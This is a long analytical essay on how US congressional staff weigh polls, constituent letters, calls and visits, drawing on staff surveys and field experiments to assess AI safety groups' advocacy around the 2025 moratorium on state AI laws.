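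Which groups an aide trusts depends heavily on party. Henderson and colleagues asked aides which national groups' positions, information and resources were important when they considered legislation. At least a quarter of Republican aides rated each of five groups highly, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Heritage Foundation. At least a quarter of Democratic aides did the same for five other groups, including the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the Center for American Progress. 49% of Democratic aides said information from unions was very or extremely important to them, compared with 7% of Republican aides.

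Columbia Magazine, in an article on the 2018 study, reported that aides routinely used information from interest groups to judge public opinion because district-level data were scarce. That information may include the groups' polls, but there is little evidence for this. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues assumed that staff relied on interest-group polls, among other sources. Their survey asked aides how useful they found various kinds of help from businesses, but it grouped polling data with talking points as "political advice", so the answers don't show how useful aides found polls alone.

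A poll sponsor is at a disadvantage if neither party's aides know it, as was the case for most AI safety groups in 2025. Joint sponsorship may be the best remedy. The Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress both opposed the moratorium, and each was on one party's list of important groups in 2016. A poll sponsored by both would have been hard to dismiss as partisan. Pairing a Republican polling firm with a Democratic one reassures aides only about who conducted the survey.

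A poll's sponsor may sometimes matter more than its result. A Republican aide could learn from the Institute for Family Studies' poll that most voters opposed the moratorium, and that a conservative family organisation opposed it too. The aide might reasonably find the organisation's position more useful to know, since the organisation, unlike most voters, would remember how the member voted.

### What staff asked AI advocates

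No published study measured how congressional staff treated AI polls in 2025. The closest evidence is two accounts by people who briefed staff on AI risk, one from 2023 and one from spring 2025. These people wanted Congress to act and relied on their own impressions.

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with staff in May and June 2023. He was working for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, and had little lobbying experience. He emailed aides who worked on technology policy and was surprised by how many replied. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who are junior to the chiefs of staff and legislative directors in the 2016 survey.

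Many aides wanted basic information, such as what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced systems. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without holding back innovation or losing to China. Aides often asked for proposals drafted as short bills, and Akash concluded that they took people who brought one more seriously. Halfway through his meetings, he also started bringing a one-page summary of his organisation and its ideas.

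His account of the meetings doesn't mention polls, but this is weak evidence that staff had no interest in them, because there were few to discuss. The AI Policy Institute's survey with YouGov came out in August 2023, after his meetings had ended. He also wasn't presenting public opinion, and aides who needed to ask what a language model is had more urgent questions than what voters thought about the technology.

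Akash and hath were careful not to read too much into the friendly reception. Akash pointed out that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not tell them a meeting had been a waste of time. Many aides seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it. In about one office in ten, the member was considering introducing an AI bill or taking a central part in someone else's. Akash counted only about four aides, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation.

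A reader who had also worked on AI policy in Washington replied that the offices easiest to meet have the least power, and that Akash had not mentioned committees. Akash agreed that committees mattered, since a chair can usually stop a bill from reaching the floor. A sponsor who can afford only a few local polls could start by polling the constituents of members on the committee likely to handle the bill.

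The other account, by Jason Green-Lowe, covers many more meetings. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced AI and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years. He described the meetings in an appeal to donors when the group was about to run out of money, so he had a reason to stress its successes. The two accounts are also not fully independent, because Akash had helped set up the group and introduced it to sympathetic staff.

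Green-Lowe wrote that the group met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. It held 406 meetings in about eight quarters, which implies roughly 50 people. If he was right, the most important audience in Congress for an AI poll is small enough for a sponsor to brief each person individually.

One of the most common questions staff asked in these meetings was "What does group X think about your policy?" They asked because most offices want to support only bills with a good chance of passing, and that depends on who is for and against them. A list of supporters answers this question, and a poll paid for by group X would too, but a poll of voters doesn't.

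Green-Lowe argued that members want laws that are both good policy and politically popular, and that they may ignore advocates who can't say whom they represent. His list of methods included meetings, expert panels, opinion articles and social events for staff, but not polling. To show public support, the group brought in volunteers from members' constituencies.

In the experience of Green-Lowe's group, proposals to ban or pause superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposals for mandatory audits led to further meetings with more senior staff and invitations to edit bills. In three cases, offices accepted the group's changes to their draft legislation, though none of those bills passed. The group favoured audits and did not campaign for a pause, so it may have presented audits more persuasively.

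The Future of Life Institute's survey came out about five months later and might have made some aides more willing to listen. But most voters in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll preferred required safety measures to a temporary ban, which suggests that the staff who were interested in audits but not a ban were fairly close to public opinion.

By 2026 some advocates, including Torres and the AI Policy Institute, were routinely taking polls to policymakers, but neither published an account of how staff responded. Advocates could collect this evidence by noting after each meeting whether the aide asked about the poll, wanted the figures for the district or used them later. Green-Lowe has given the most specific report so far of what moved offices on AI, and he found that they paid attention when they heard from their own constituents.

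## What calls, letters and visits add to survey numbers

Congressional offices have a routine for handling letters from constituents, but usually none for handling polls. When a voter sends an email, the office's software files it, someone usually answers it, and it may be included in a count that senior staff see before a vote. Groups that lobby on AI therefore have good reason to get voters to contact Congress as well as to poll them.

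### How an office logs a message

Suppose a nurse emails her representative to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The office first checks her address, because staff count only people who live in the district or state as constituents. A junior aide or intern labels the message by topic and may also record that she opposes the ban. The office's software counts the messages on each topic, and the office sends a reply, often a standard letter. The rest of the staff learn what people have been writing about from a regular mail report.

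Congressional offices may not record every message they receive. In *Managing constituent correspondence*, Abernathy reports on a survey of 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. Letters and emails mostly enter the database automatically, and 95% of offices recorded all of them. Staff have to type in phone calls, which 79% of offices recorded. Only 9% recorded Facebook messages and 6% Twitter messages.

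While 89% of the offices labelled messages by issue, only 65% noted which side the constituent was on. In the other third, the nurse's email would count as a message about AI, but nobody checking the database later could tell that she opposed the ban. The mail reports contained even less. About half the offices listed only the issues that drew the most messages, and 17% listed no issues at all. Only nine offices said they reported how many constituents were for and against. A small AI campaign could easily go unmentioned in a week when voters were angry about something else.

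The tallies offices make before a vote can be more detailed. One chief of staff told Henderson and colleagues that during the 2017 fight over repealing the Affordable Care Act, his office sorted its messages into three groups: people who opposed repeal because they wanted to keep the law, people who opposed repeal because they thought it didn't go far enough, and people who supported it. The office concluded that most constituents who had written opposed the bill. A count like this is possible only if someone recorded each person's position. A voter can help by naming the bill and saying "support" or "oppose" in the first line.

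LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* is much more pessimistic. It summarises Samantha McDonald's survey of staff in 26 offices. McDonald, then a doctoral student, concluded that contact from constituents "rarely influences policy". Offices used this contact to roughly track opinion and to send thank-you letters. Staff described much of it as misinformed, too late or unrelated to the member's work.

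McDonald surveyed only junior staff, as the Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* points out. Junior aides know what happens to a message when it arrives, but they may not know what a legislative director tells the member before a vote. Their low opinion of the mail still matters, because an aide who thinks the mail is worthless has little reason to pass it on.

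### What a message shows that a poll cannot

A message to a congressional office comes from a named person at an address in the district, whereas the main AI polls of 2025 had only a handful of respondents in each district and did not identify them. Someone may also spend half an hour, unpaid, writing a letter in their own words, while answering a survey question about preemption takes a few seconds and often earns a small reward. Staff treat the extra effort as a sign that the person will notice how the member votes and might volunteer or donate at the next election.

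Calls, letters and visits help offset the polls' biggest weakness, that few voters rank AI among their main concerns. If only 1% of the adults in a House district put AI first, that is still about 6,000 people. An office would notice if even 60 of them wrote in the same week.

But messages are a poor guide to what the whole district thinks. A House district has about 760,000 people, so 200 letters come from about one resident in 3,800. Wealthier people and members of organisations are more likely to write. Broockman and Ryan also found that citizens prefer to contact legislators of their own party. A Democratic and a Republican senator from the same state may therefore get quite different impressions of the same voters. A good poll corrects for this by including people who would never write to Congress.

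### The letter experiment

The 2016 survey of senior congressional aides included an experiment on which letters they would take seriously. Henderson and colleagues asked each aide to imagine that their office had received letters from constituents about a bill. They randomly varied the number of letters, whether the letters supported or opposed the bill, whether the wording was similar, and how the writers described themselves. Aides answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 4. The table shows the average answers.

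| What the aide read | Likely to mention the letters to the member | Significant in advice | Representative of constituents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | 2.08 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| 20 letters | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| 200 letters | 3.44 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Different wording | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| Similar wording | 2.59 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Writers identify as constituents | 2.92 | 2.53 | 2.23 |
| Employees of a large local company | 3.00 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
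| Members of a non-profit citizens' group | 2.53 | 2.24 | 1.94 |

The first few letters made the most difference. Going from 2 letters to 20 raised the likelihood of a mention by 0.92 points, and going from 20 to 200 raised it by another 0.44. On average, each of the first 18 extra letters therefore had about 20 times the effect of each of the next 180. The second increase might be due to chance, since it falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. On the other two questions, 200 letters did not do clearly better than 20.

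When letters had similar wording, aides were 0.49 points less likely to mention them and gave them 0.46 points less weight in their advice. The similarity barely changed how representative the letters seemed. Aides apparently accepted that the senders held the opinion but doubted that they cared much about it.

The researchers compared one feature at a time, so the results don't directly show whether 200 similar letters would have more effect than 20 different ones. If the effects add up, the two would be about equal, because the extra 180 letters add 0.44 points and the similar wording subtracts 0.49. A campaign would then do about as well by helping 20 people write their own letters as by getting 200 to send its text.

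Aides rated letters from members of a citizens' group as the least representative, at 1.94, compared with 2.23 for letters from people described only as constituents. That gap could be chance. Even if all 101 aides in the survey answered, only about 34 saw each description, so the margin of error on the difference is about 0.35. Letters from employees of a local company scored 0.68 higher than letters from group members, a gap too large to be chance. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found it troubling that aides thought letters from a company's employees more representative than letters from ordinary constituents.

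An AI safety group would do well to have supporters write as residents and mention their jobs and why they care. A nurse whose hospital uses AI to decide which patients to see first can tell an aide more than someone who writes only as a member of an organisation the aide has never heard of.

All of this evidence comes from what aides said they would do with hypothetical letters. Nearly two-thirds said they would be at least somewhat likely to mention the letters, but a busy aide might forget to, and the member might vote the same way regardless.

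### Experiments on real votes

Two experiments on state legislators measured votes directly. In the first, a New Hampshire coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces asked its supporters to email their legislators. Daniel Bergan, a researcher at Michigan State University, had the coalition direct these emails only to a randomly chosen group of legislators. In his later summary, *Ask the expert*, Bergan (2023) wrote that the emails increased support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points.

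An average of about three emails per legislator produced this effect, according to *Writing your representatives*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. The analysis suggests that most were probably form letters, which a campaign writes and a constituent only signs, although Bergan's paper didn't specify. If that is right, form letters can work on a legislator who gets hardly any other mail.

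The second experiment took place in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) includes the script for the calls. A consulting firm phoned residents, told them about a boy who had taken his own life after an assault by older students, and offered to connect them to their legislator free of charge. The firm aimed to send each legislator 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, depending on which of three treatment groups the legislator was in, and to spread the calls evenly over that period. It aimed to send none to legislators in the control group. Legislators in the treatment groups were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the control group.

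More calls had no detectable extra effect. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests this is because state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most issues, so even a handful of calls may be enough. This fits the letter experiment, where most of the benefit came from the first 20 letters.

The Michigan estimate is imprecise. The state has 148 legislators, so if the four groups were the same size, only 37 were in the control group. Twelve percentage points of 37 legislators is between four and five people, so a few members with unrelated reasons for their votes could have changed the result noticeably. Randomising within groups of similar legislators reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

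There is also no good evidence that calls work better on one party. Bergan and Cole tested whether the effect of calls varied with ten characteristics of legislators, and only party seemed to matter. But if there were no real differences, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). When they corrected for the number of tests, the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

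The harder problem is applying these results to Congress. Three emails to a New Hampshire legislator, who represents about 3,000 people, amount to one per 1,000 constituents. The same rate in a US House district would produce about 760 emails. Michigan's 22 calls, in a state House district of about 90,000 people, would be equivalent to about 185 in a US House district. According to *Writing your representatives*, a member of Congress may now receive around 3,000 messages a week, so 185 calls over two weeks would be about 3% of the messages the office receives.

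Bergan also expects weaker effects on well-known issues that divide the parties. The anti-bullying bill was not well known and did not divide the parties, though some Republicans opposed it. The moratorium was arguably similar in May 2025, when some House members who voted for it didn't know it was in the budget bill. By November, President Trump had publicly backed preemption, so a few dozen calls would probably have had less effect on a Republican's vote.

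*Writing your representatives* uses the two experiments to estimate the effect of messages to Congress. It scales the results by population, doubles the number of messages needed because Congress gets more attention, and concludes that 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote. The estimate is a useful warning against expecting too much, but the true number could be several times higher or lower because each experiment covered only one bill in one state.

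Professional lobbyists did worse in similar tests. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) describes four experiments in two state legislatures, in which three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators expert information about bills. This had no significant effect on whether legislators sponsored the bills or supported them on social media. The same kind of information did have an effect when a member of the legislature's staff provided it.

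These null results don't contradict the Michigan experiment, because the lobbyists offered expertise, while the Michigan callers showed that voters cared. The lobbyists also made contact only once or twice, and lobbyists usually attribute their influence to long relationships. But the results suggest that legislators discount information from people paid to persuade them, as Loomis warned they might discount sponsored polls.

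### What staff say would move an undecided member

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like Michigan's on votes in Congress, so advocates often rely on surveys of staff. The Congressional Management Foundation asked 194 senior managers and mail staff how much various kinds of contact would influence a member who had not reached a firm decision (*Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill*, 2011). *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reported answers to the same question from a 2015 survey.

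| Contact with the Washington office | "A lot" of influence, 2010 | Some or a lot, 2010 | Some or a lot, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit from constituents | 46% | 97% | 94% |
| Email in the constituent's own words | 19% | 88% | 92% |
| Phone call | 14% | 86% | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 82% | 83% |
| Form email | 1% | 51% | 56% |

The first column is more informative than the last two, because it separates visits from everything else and puts form emails close to zero. Advocates usually quote the high figures in the last two columns, but "some influence" is a weak standard, by which a lobbyist does nearly as well as a constituent. As in the 2016 survey, staff may also have given flattering answers. The question applied only to undecided members, and there may be few of them when party leaders have taken a position.

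According to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources*, the foundation also found that 70% of staff said it took fewer than 50 personalised emails to get their office's *attention*, while 16% said fewer than 50 form emails would make the office *consider* doing what the emails asked. These figures aren't quite comparable, because getting an office's attention is easier than getting it to consider an action. Neither figure measures changes in votes. The finding is therefore weaker than the rule of thumb it has become among advocates, that fewer than 50 personal messages can move an undecided member.

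Staff have practical reasons for discounting form emails. Form emails make up 70% to 90% of the messages that members receive from constituents, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress*. In 2010, 53% of staff thought that most form campaigns sent messages without the constituent's knowledge or approval, and in 2015, 47% thought so. One chief of staff told Henderson and colleagues that his office had replied to a message and the constituent had answered that they never wrote. The constituent had apparently forgotten putting their name on a form email.

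The House also has a separate electronic channel for mass mailings from advocacy groups. Its designers wanted to make these messages easier to sort, but it may also have made them easier to ignore. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* describes research with a similar conclusion: because email is now so easy to send, legislators can no longer learn much from the number of messages they receive.

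Visits avoid these problems because they are always deliberate, but how visitors are described can affect whom they meet. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes an experiment in which a campaign group requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior policymakers were three to four times more likely to attend when the request called the visitors local donors than when it called them local constituents. Ordinary voters who come to talk about AI will therefore probably meet a junior aide, and may want to leave something on paper that the aide can pass on.

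### Messages and visits about AI

The largest count of messages about AI comes from ControlAI. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, reported that more than 30,000 people had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The total includes messages to both American and British lawmakers from December 2024 to January 2026.

The 30,000 people sent an average of about five messages each. An American has one representative and two senators, and a British voter has one member of the House of Commons, so many people must have written to the same office more than once. An office that removes duplicates would count far fewer people than messages. The number of people is therefore a better measure of support than the number of messages.

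The 30,000 people were also thinly spread. Even if all of them were American and evenly divided among the House districts, there would be 69 per district, or about five a month. Some were British, so the real average was lower. In most offices that would not have put AI among the top issues in a mail report, though a burst of messages in the week before a vote might have. A campaign could have more influence with the same effort by recruiting supporters in the districts of committee members or others who were undecided.

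None of these figures shows that the messages changed anyone's mind. ControlAI's results in Britain allow a rough check, because the group counts the lawmakers who have publicly supported its campaign. By one estimate, over 10,000 emails from constituents accounted for roughly five to ten of the more than 110 supporters, or between 5% and 9%. That is at least 1,000 emails for each supporter gained.

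Meetings seem to have worked much better than emails. According to Andrea, about half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed went on to support the campaign. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of meetings, since lawmakers who agree to a briefing on superintelligence are probably more open to the subject. Emails may also have persuaded some lawmakers to accept a meeting, and so contributed to the meetings' results. And members of the House of Lords have no constituents to write to them. Still, if emails alone were very effective, they should have won more than ten supporters.

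British results may not carry over to the United States. A backbench member of parliament risks little by signing a statement about superintelligence, while a Republican who voted against preemption in late 2025 would have defied the president. ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, but the number of briefings, like the number of messages sent, measures activity rather than results.

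Other groups used different kinds of contact. Demand Progress ran a petition drive, which collects names quickly but asks even less of each supporter than an email. A petition is of little use to a congressional office unless it lists addresses, so staff can identify their constituents. PauseAI published a lobbying guide, and its volunteers met with congressional offices. Meetings take more effort and let aides ask questions.

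The Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's group, arranged for students to visit congressional offices. Students have an obvious stake in how AI affects future work, and they cost little to recruit. But a student who goes to university in one state and votes in another should visit the office of the member they can vote for, or at least explain their connection to the office they visit.

It is hard to tell how much such efforts contributed to the 99–1 vote against the moratorium, because governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups were lobbying the same senators at the same time. The logs of congressional offices would be better evidence than the campaigns' own totals. An office that logged dozens of calls about state AI laws in late June, most of them against the moratorium, would at least have known that its voters were angry.

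An advocacy group could find out more by copying the New Hampshire design. Before a House vote on preemption, it would ask supporters to write to a random half of members and not to the rest. Even if all 435 members voted, and split evenly, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about 9 percentage points, so the experiment would miss a small effect. Few campaigners would also agree to leave half the House alone before a vote they wanted to win.

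### Using polls and constituents together

A poll is most useful to a constituent for countering the suspicion that their views are unusual. In the letter experiment, only about four in ten aides thought the letters were even somewhat representative of the district. If a visitor can add that 55% of voters nationally opposed the moratorium and 18% supported it, the aide has some reason to think that others in the district agree. A district poll would be stronger evidence. The constituent, in turn, shows that at least some of those voters care enough to act.

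Citing evidence may also make a message more credible to a legislator who disagrees with it. Bergan and two colleagues asked elected local officials to judge an imaginary email about raising the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email rated its writer lower on every measure, including how well the writer understood the issue and how representative the writer was. When the email summarised and cited a study, officials were more likely to think the writer understood the issue, and the other ratings did not suffer. The experiment measured officials' opinions of the writer, not their votes. The cited study was also about the policy itself, and a poll on what voters want might impress officials less.

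Mail staff seem to want local facts more than personal stories. In the foundation's 2010 survey, 77% said it was helpful for a message to explain a bill's effect on the district or state, and 74% said it was helpful to give the writer's reasons, but only 48% said it was helpful to include a personal story. A Tennessee musician who wrote about the moratorium could have done all three by explaining how the state's law against AI imitations of voices protected their work.

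Polls can mislead a group that is trying to get people to write, because the argument that raises the most concern in a survey may not be the one that gets people to act. Magee describes experiments by Levine and Kline on a list of 101,451 people, in which some emails about climate change warned of a threat to the reader's own health or food. The warnings made people more concerned about the climate, but signatures on a petition fell by 13% and 15%. In a later experiment, describing the health benefits of clean energy raised the number of signatures.

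Warnings about extinction could have the same effect, since few messages are more threatening. But climate change is a more familiar subject, and ControlAI did get 30,000 people to write about extinction. A group can test this cheaply by emailing half its list about the danger and the other half about what a safety law would achieve, then counting how many people in each half contact Congress.

How a group asks its supporters to act also affects how many do. In experiments by Hahrie Han that Magee describes, 3.7% of a health-care group's members signed a pledge after a standard email, compared with 11% after an email that quoted their own earlier words. Phone calls that mentioned members' past involvement and asked for their advice raised attendance at the next event from 1.4% to 11%. An AI safety group that needs ten constituents to visit an undecided member of Congress may have more success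 phoning its supporters in that district than emailing its whole list.
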